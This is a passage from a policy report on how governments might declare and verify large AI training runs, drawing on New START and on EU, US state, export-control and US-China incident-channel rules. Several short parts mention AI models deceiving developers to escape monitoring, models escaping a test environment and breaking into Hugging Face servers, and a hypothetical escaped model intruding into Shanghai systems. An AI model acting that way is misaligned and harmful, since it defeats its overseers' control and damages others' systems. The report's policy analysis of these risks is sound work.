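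The timing would have to be different too. Twenty-four hours' notice is plenty for telling a radar crew what to expect, but far too short for arranging talks or access for testers. A launch also happens at one moment, whereas a developer may run experiments for weeks, start the main run, stop it and restart from a saved copy. Governments would have to define when a training run starts, for example when a developer reserves enough chips for a run above the threshold.

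New START's rules on prototypes are probably a better precedent than the launch notice. A country had to report when the first prototype of a new missile arrived at a declared site, and again when the missile was about to become a new type. An AI agreement could require one notice before a large run begins and another 30 days before the developer starts to use or sell the model. The second would be easier to enforce, because other governments can usually see that a company has released a model. By then, the developer would also have some test results to report.

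### How the exchange broke down

Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, after carrying out 328. The data exchange continued, and in February 2021 the two sides extended the treaty by five years, the maximum it allowed.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In November it postponed a meeting of the joint commission due to discuss the problem, and in January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty.

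President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help and that the West now wanted to inspect them. Iran has since made a similar argument about the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. New START allowed both sides to put their weapons under shelters, but many Russian bombers were still in the open when Ukrainian drones hit them in June 2025, so the treaty was not obviously to blame for their exposure.

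New START allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice but has no clause on suspension, and Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The original START, by contrast, let a country suspend nearly the whole verification system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis, as Baker notes. A provision for a short, clearly limited pause might be worth including in an AI agreement, so that a government under pressure has an alternative to stopping all cooperation.

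The United States responded by withholding its half-yearly data in March 2023, after Russia had refused to provide its own. On 1 June it also stopped sending notices about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. Withholding information is the obvious penalty when two countries report only to each other, but in this case it left both sides knowing less and did not bring Russia back into compliance.

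Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits until they expired. The Americans could still count silos and submarines from space, but not the warheads on the missiles. The treaty's most important limit, the one on warheads, was in force without the inspections meant to check it from March 2020 until the treaty expired almost six years later.

New START ended on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months later, the talks had not begun. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports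 that the Kremlin said in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

| Information | Position in late 2026 |
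|---|---|
| On-site inspections | None since March 2020 |
| Half-yearly database | Last full exchange in September 2022 |
| Notices of movements and other changes | Russia stopped in early 2023, the United States in June 2023 |
| Notice of missile launches | Still required by the 1988 agreement |
| Notice of one major bomber exercise a year | Still required by a 1989 agreement |

The two surviving notification duties have no expiry date. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires 14 days' notice. Either side must give 12 months' warning before ending that agreement or the 1988 launch agreement. Both governments said in 2023 that they would keep announcing launches, and in May 2026 Pacific Forum still described the launch agreement as a model of risk reduction that can survive extreme political tension. The notices are not normally public,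 so outsiders cannot check that one precedes every launch.

The surviving agreements probably lasted in part because they impose no limits, require neither country to admit foreign inspectors, and reduce a danger that both face even when they are barely speaking. An agreement to share information about AI incidents, such as the channel between the United States and China, fits this description better than a register of training runs does.

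### What Baker concluded for AI treaties

In April 2023, Baker published the first detailed study of what the designers of AI treaties might learn from nuclear verification. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers the IAEA's inspections, the American-Russian treaties and the bans on nuclear tests, including how often each system missed a serious violation.

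The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors did, as in Iraq. But neither the United States nor Russia is widely thought to have kept far more weapons than their treaties allowed, so nobody knows how well their system would have detected such a violation. In the three treaties with extensive verification, Baker found one accusation of serious secret cheating. The United States said that Russia had developed and tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and eventually left that treaty.

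Baker's conclusion for AI was "qualified optimism". The study considers rules on training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips, with mechanisms in the chips themselves, such as a log that reveals tampering, to show what they have done. Baker then compares the likely objections with ones that states had already overcome:

- Governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.
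- Companies might fear that inspectors would steal secrets, but inspectors have worked close to warheads and sensitive centrifuges under agreed precautions.
- Inspections would cost money, but by Baker's rough estimate no more than the IAEA's, whose verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

This optimism depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them, and on governments setting up a limited system early, with rules they can strengthen later. The nuclear systems grew this way. The first American-Soviet limits, in 1972, relied on satellites alone, the 1987 treaty added inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and START extended inspections to long-range ones.

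The comparison of locations is convincing, but the one about secrets is weaker. Inspectors only need to count warheads, so the warheads can stay under soft covers. To check a training run, inspectors need to know what the chips computed, which is much closer to what the company wants to hide. Baker also judges a verification system mainly by whether it detects cheating. New START met that standard but still collapsed because one government no longer wanted the other's inspectors on its bases, and better verification hardware would not have prevented that.

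Scher and Thiergart's estimate that development would take years already made the technical side of Baker's plan look slow, and newer work has broadened the technical options. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they say vary in maturity. They also examine how to turn a general goal into a checkable claim. A claim that a training run used less than 10^27 FLOP can be checked, unlike a claim that a company develops AI responsibly.

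Baker's approach covers only development that needs enormous amounts of computing, so the growing importance of post-training and better algorithms is a more serious problem for it. Baker acknowledged that algorithms and data are harder to track than chips. In 2023 it was more reasonable to assume that the most capable models would come from the largest runs.

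## National rules that collect information on AI training and clusters

A government can share only what it knows about training runs, and most governments know very little. Washington and Moscow owned the missiles they declared to each other, and states that report to the IAEA license the plants that hold the nuclear material. But private companies own most large AI clusters and decide what to train on them. Unless a law requires a company to report a run, officials may first learn of it when the company announces the model.

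The European Union has a law for collecting information on AI training and clusters. The United States had one for 15 months and dropped it, but it still learns a good deal about clusters abroad through its export controls. China's rules concern AI services offered to the public and hardly apply to training.

### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

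The order also required anyone who possessed or acquired a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that peak takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, or 50,000 in 8-bit.

The definition of a cluster counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company that linked three sites of 60,000 chips each could have avoided reporting any of them as a cluster. It would still have had to report a large training run on them.

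The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed detailed rules in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have had to report whether it was doing anything above the thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Because companies had to look six months ahead, the bureau would usually have learned of a run before it began, even one lasting only 90 days. A company planning to start a run on 1 February would have had to report it by mid-January at the latest, and probably in October.

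Belfield, writing that same month, expected these duties to grow. Companies that gave advance notice of a run might later have to submit a risk assessment before starting it, and eventually get approval. Data centre reports might lead to audits and inspections. President Donald Trump ended the duties four months later when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished its rule. No federal law has replaced the order.

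### California and New York

The main American reporting laws now come from two states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts post-training as well as the original run. It applies to developers once they start training such a model. Most of the heavier duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and then rewrote it to match California's more closely. The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page repeals the 2025 version and puts a new one in its place. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws require identical risk-management frameworks and public reports on new models, as Morrison Foerster's *New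 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, but they differ in other ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Filing before a model is in use | None | A statement of the company's identity, contacts and ownership |
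| Report of a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

Neither law requires a company to announce a training run. California's public report is due when the developer releases the model, and must cover topics including the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and, for large companies, summaries of risk assessments. The report does not have to include the amount of compute, the site or the dates of training. New York requires a statement earlier, before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But the statement identifies the company, not the training run. IRMI notes that the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

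California does collect one kind of information before a model's release. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These developers increasingly use a new model internally for months before selling it, so the state could learn from a summary about a powerful model that the public has not heard of.

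California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow and has four categories. The first two are theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but they count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring and thereby showing a materially higher risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test environment, so OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that it fell outside all four categories.

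California's officials may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law does not name foreign governments as recipients, so a report would normally reach one only through the federal government. The summaries on internal use would probably interest another government more than anything else California collects, but they are not on the list of documents that officials may share, even with the federal government.

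The threshold is also becoming a problem. If Anthropic's account of its 2026 models is right, most of them are not frontier models under either law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, considering thresholds elsewhere and whether outsiders can check who is covered. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

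In California, a large developer that fails to report, or lies about its safety measures, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A few hours' training on the largest clusters costs more than that, so bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

At the federal level, the Trump administration has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who do this enough authority, and use independent auditors. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

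The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board hold a first review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

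None of these commitments requires a company to tell the government about a training run. The reports go to the company's own board. The accord could still be useful later, because an auditor will have to keep records of what a company trained and tested, and a government with the legal power to request them would have existing records to use.

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would go further than the accord. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they would presumably hear about a large run as early as anyone. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER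 Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a working duty to declare large training runs. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A model presumed to have these capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The compute count includes the main run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

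Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The second condition matters more because a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed reaches 10^25 FLOP in under three days, but the company reserves the chips long before then and knows roughly how large the run will be. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore say developers should estimate the total before they start the main run. Developers can use the usual calculation from chips, speed and running time, with an error of up to 30%.

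The notification can be brief, since it only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may add arguments that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer must also keep a more detailed technical file up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The file describes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it also covers evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave.

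This is most of what another government would want to know, but the Act's list does not include where the developer trained the model. The AI Office could probably request the location as a detail relevant to training, but no company has to provide it unless asked.

Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category much more easily than it would fit any of California's categories.

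Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. The Commission and EU governments may still exchange such information with a foreign regulator where necessary, if they have an arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Of all the AI reporting laws discussed here, only the EU's expressly sets out how information could be shared with another country. The practical difficulty is finding a counterpart, because the United States has no federal AI regulator to sign such an arrangement.

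The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to false or incomplete answers. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

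The EU also collects information through its energy-efficiency rules, which require operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures every year. Large AI clusters are far above this threshold. The reports come too late to give advance notice of a training run and do not cover what the servers are computing, but officials could use them to check whether a declared cluster is about as large as its owner says.

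The AI Act's main weakness for an international register is that it regulates only products on the European market. If a company trains a model and uses it only internally in another country, or sells it everywhere except Europe, it can argue that it has no obligations to the Commission. A company could also delay its European launch and claim it had not yet decided to sell there. This gap matters little for commercial models, because most leading developers want European customers, but it means the Act would not cover secret government projects at all.

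### What China's filings cover

Chinese companies must give their government a lot of information about AI, but mostly about what a service will say to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures build on an older rule on recommendation algorithms, which requires the filing within ten working days of the service's start. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's own assessment of it.

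The assessment does cover training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must sample each data source and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. They must also test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. During an inspection, officials can ask about the source, size and type of the training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works.

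The measures set no compute threshold and do not require providers to report the number of chips or the dates of a training run. Article 2 also excludes companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore carry out the country's largest training run without filing anything until it prepared to launch a service. Belfield mentions a draft for a Chinese AI law with a compute threshold, but it has not become law.

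The Chinese government probably knows more than these rules imply. Large data centres need an energy review before construction, the state owns much of the telecoms industry that builds them, and few companies would refuse an informal request from an official. But informal knowledge is awkward to share, because nobody has agreed what the figures mean or who is responsible if they are wrong. The measures also require inspectors to keep trade and state secrets confidential and forbid them to pass them to others illegally, and they contain no equivalent of the EU's provision for foreign regulators.

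### Export licences as a source of information

The US government gets much of its information about clusters abroad from export controls. Most advanced AI chips contain American technology, so the government can require a licence before they go to a foreign data centre and attach conditions, including reports on the chips and their users. The licensing authority therefore gets information about a foreign site that the host government may not have.

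The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes how the rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The threshold for weights was again 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the aim as giving countries and companies access to large clusters if they accepted certain safety and security measures. Data centre operators could apply for a general approval to build either in many countries or in a single one, and in return took on security and reporting obligations.

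If the bureau had enforced the rule, it would have had something close to a global register of large clusters, though only the US government would have had access to it. Chip companies and several partner governments objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before most exporters had to comply, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Licences for China itself now carry some of the same conditions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications for certain chips. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list any intended remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips to confirm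 the performance stated in the application. Remote users matter because a data centre can rent out its chips over the internet.

Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover such rentals. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia from someone else, although it needed a licence to receive the same chips, even at a foreign subsidiary. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated that licence requirement in May.

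The rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the site will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters, foundries and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Sites that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting computing in third countries.

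"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

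An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 16,000 (1,000 times 16). The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, while the 2023 order's threshold for a cluster was about 100,000. At 40% of peak speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. The bureau will receive reports on customers far too small to train a frontier model, and may have trouble finding the few large ones among them.

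Multiplying speed by bit length fixes a problem with earlier thresholds, which companies could get below by choosing a different kind of arithmetic. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones now gets the same score either way. The rule also counts linked data centres that share work as one, which the 2023 order did not do. An international register could use both methods.

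The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil separately because the bureau sees a high risk that chips there will be diverted to unauthorised users. Exporting advanced chips to these countries now requires a licence whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but only if the exporter reports to the bureau. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls, so their governments have a strong incentive to help the US government find out who is renting which chips.

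These licences provide information about chips, owners and customers, but not about training runs. An operator that reports a customer with 5,000 chips does not have to say whether the customer is training a model or serving one. Services such as online shopping recommendations need no licence, so an operator that relies on this exemption has to know whether its customer's work qualifies.

American law keeps licensing information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The US government could therefore share it with an ally fairly easily, but the host country has no right to see it. Foreign companies supply the information because they want the chips, and their governments receive nothing in return. An agreement that relied on the same leverage would quickly get declarations from countries that depend on American chips, but it would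 give China no reason to join.

### A large run in the Gulf

Suppose an American company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates on 100,000 H100s. It decides on 1 February 2027 to reserve the chips, starts the run on 1 March and finishes on 30 May, having used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It begins using the model internally in June and releases it in the United States and Europe on 1 September.

Whether the US government learns about advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates depends on which company receives them. In July 2026 the bureau gave the Emirates much easier access to American technology. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists eight American companies that can receive advanced chips there without a licence: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Emirati government agencies can too, as can the local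 AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval expires in April 2027 unless they become American companies or apply again. Anthropic is not on the July list, so it would need a licence. It could instead apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

If the company is on the list, this is who learns of the run before the launch:

| Recipient | What it is told | When |
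|---|---|---|
| European Commission | That the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | By 15 February, two weeks after the company knows |
| US federal government | Nothing about the run | – |
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Within about three months of June |
| New York | The company's identity, contacts and owners | Before it deploys a frontier model there |
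| Chinese government | Nothing | – |

The first row assumes that the company already plans to sell the model in Europe. If the company claimed that the duty began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the deadline would be 17 March, when the run would be less than a fifth complete. Even then, officials in Brussels would know about an American company's largest project before any official in Washington had a right to know. Article 78 requires the Brussels officials to have a confidentiality arrangement with a country before they forward the notice to it.

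The Emirati government would know about the building and its power supply. If a local company owned the data centre, the government could probably find out who was using it, but not how large the run was. Japan, India and every other country would learn of the model on 1 September.

If the data centre in the example were in Malaysia, the exporter would have to report the chips to the bureau, but still not the training run. If a Chinese company rented even 1,000 of the H100s in the Emirates, the operator would need a licence, because approval to receive chips does not override the rule on remote access. The US government would then know more about this small customer than about an American training run using a hundred times as many chips in the same building.

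The bureau could fix part of this by requiring companies to notify it of every run above 10^26 operations as a condition of staying on the Emirati list, just as it already makes reports a condition of the exemption in Malaysia. The companies would have little ground to object, since most of them must report much the same information to the EU.

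## The US-China channel for AI incidents and other government links

In the Gulf example, the Chinese government would learn nothing about the training run until the model's release, and no existing agreement between Washington and Beijing would change that. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved narrower measures, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel through which each government would warn the other about serious AI incidents. By late November neither government appeared to have opened the channel.

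### From Geneva to Beijing

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that a technology director from the National Security Council and an acting State Department envoy led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings calls this a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks.

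The results were modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's position then disappeared when the US administration changed.

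Official contact resumed only when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Accounts of the summit also mentioned "standard guardrails" for AI, but the governments signed no framework and, as The Next Web pointed out, had not publicly agreed what the guardrails would cover.

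### The September agreement

Different people led the new talks. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry later called the meetings the first AI dialogue and said they took place under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

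Xi arrived in Washington three days after the Manhattan meeting. At the White House Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that day. The commitments appeared soon afterwards in two separate statements, one in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and one from the Chinese government. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

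| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |

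The White House says that both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". This probably makes no practical difference, since American officials use the two terms for the same technology. More importantly, neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office to receive the report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. By contrast, the 1988 agreement on missile launches specifies which events require notice, what the notice must contain and how many hours in advance it must be given.

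Bessent had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The published wording does not include that limit, so it remains an American proposal. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Associated Press, 2026, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*). An AI incident involving a military system could plausibly belong in either channel, and officials would need to decide in advance which one to use.

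### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan in New York on 10 November. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. Such an exchange could do more to prevent accidents than the channel, but no Chinese official had publicly promised one.

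Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, reported Bessent as saying that Washington and Beijing were still setting up the channel. A week later, public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Reuters' report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The understanding goes beyond the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed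 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. It gives neither government any new information about the other's systems.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase appears in neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor any known official text. The phrase is safer to read as a loose description of the talks than as a commitment.

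This is where the main items stood in late November:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September, after a first session that month |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, still being set up on 10 November |
| Alerts only for national security threats | Proposed by the United States |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent |
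| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported by an aggregator |
| Notice of large training runs | Neither agreed nor publicly proposed |

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks promised for November. The next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### Who would pick up the phone

The Asia Society argues that fragmented bureaucracies can turn a leaders' promise into a channel without a process. The talks so far support this. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department dealt with the Chinese foreign ministry, while in 2026 the US Treasury has dealt with China's lead trade negotiators. None of these bodies defends computer networks or tests AI models, so they would have to pass any warning on quickly to someone who does. Norway's 1995 notice about its research rocket failed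 at this step, reaching Moscow but not the radar crews.

Using the trade talks for the AI channel helps because these officials speak often and have access to their leaders, but it also exposes the channel to trade disputes. When Vice Premier He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and the US trade representative on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about new American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The published summary of the call does not mention AI. Ten days later, Washington tightened its chip controls again. If Beijing suspended the trade talks in protest, the AI dialogue could stop too.

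The channel also needs regular use. In February 2023, after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. The two militaries already had a telephone link, but having one did not oblige either side to answer. Kelly and colleagues described their article on the planned incident line as a case for "a habit of talking". The American and Russian centres, which test their line every two hours, are an example of such a habit. A weekly test message between duty officers would take little effort, and the officers would learn early if one side had stopped taking part.

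### A warning about an accident and a notice about a run

Governments use an incident channel to report something that has already gone wrong, whereas a register would record a training run before it had produced anything. This difference determines what the receiving government can do with the information.

Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, and breaks into servers in Shanghai. Chinese security staff see an intrusion from American addresses and have a few hours to decide whether the US government is attacking them. A warning through the channel could include the addresses the model is using, the flaw it exploits and how to shut it out. The staff could then block the model and advise their leaders not to retaliate.

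An assurance that the incident was accidental would help much less than technical details, because a government carrying out a real attack would say the same thing. The details make the message believable because Chinese staff can check them against their own logs within minutes. But American security officials would be most reluctant to send those details, because if the flaw also existed in unpatched American systems, a rival could use the warning to break into them.

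The US government might not hear about the incident in time. No federal AI law would require the company to tell federal officials, and even New York's new law will allow 72 hours for a report to the state. If the company took all of that time and a state official then called the Treasury, the message could reach Beijing on the fourth day. Unless the United States requires companies to report such incidents within hours, the channel will depend on their goodwill.

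A register would not have helped in Shanghai, because a declaration months earlier that the company was training a large model contains no clue that the model has since escaped. It would help with slower decisions:

| Decision for the receiving government | Incident channel | Register of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to treat an intrusion as an attack | Useful if the warning comes within hours | Little help |
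| Which systems to disconnect or repair | Useful if the warning includes technical details | No help |
| Whether to check its own models for the same fault | Useful if the sender explains the cause | No help |
| Whether to seek talks or testing before a model's release | Usually too late | Useful if notice comes before the run |
| When to prepare for a jump in foreign capabilities | Little help | Useful, but only for gains that need more compute |

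The two would also support each other. For example, a register of companies that had recently finished large runs would help an official investigating a strange intrusion decide whom to call.

Governments will probably find the channel easier to accept than a register, because a warning reveals little about who is ahead. But a government that sends a warning has to admit a failure, often before it understands the cause, so it might prefer to wait and hope that nobody abroad notices. The September agreement has no published rule against waiting.

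### Proposals for running the channel

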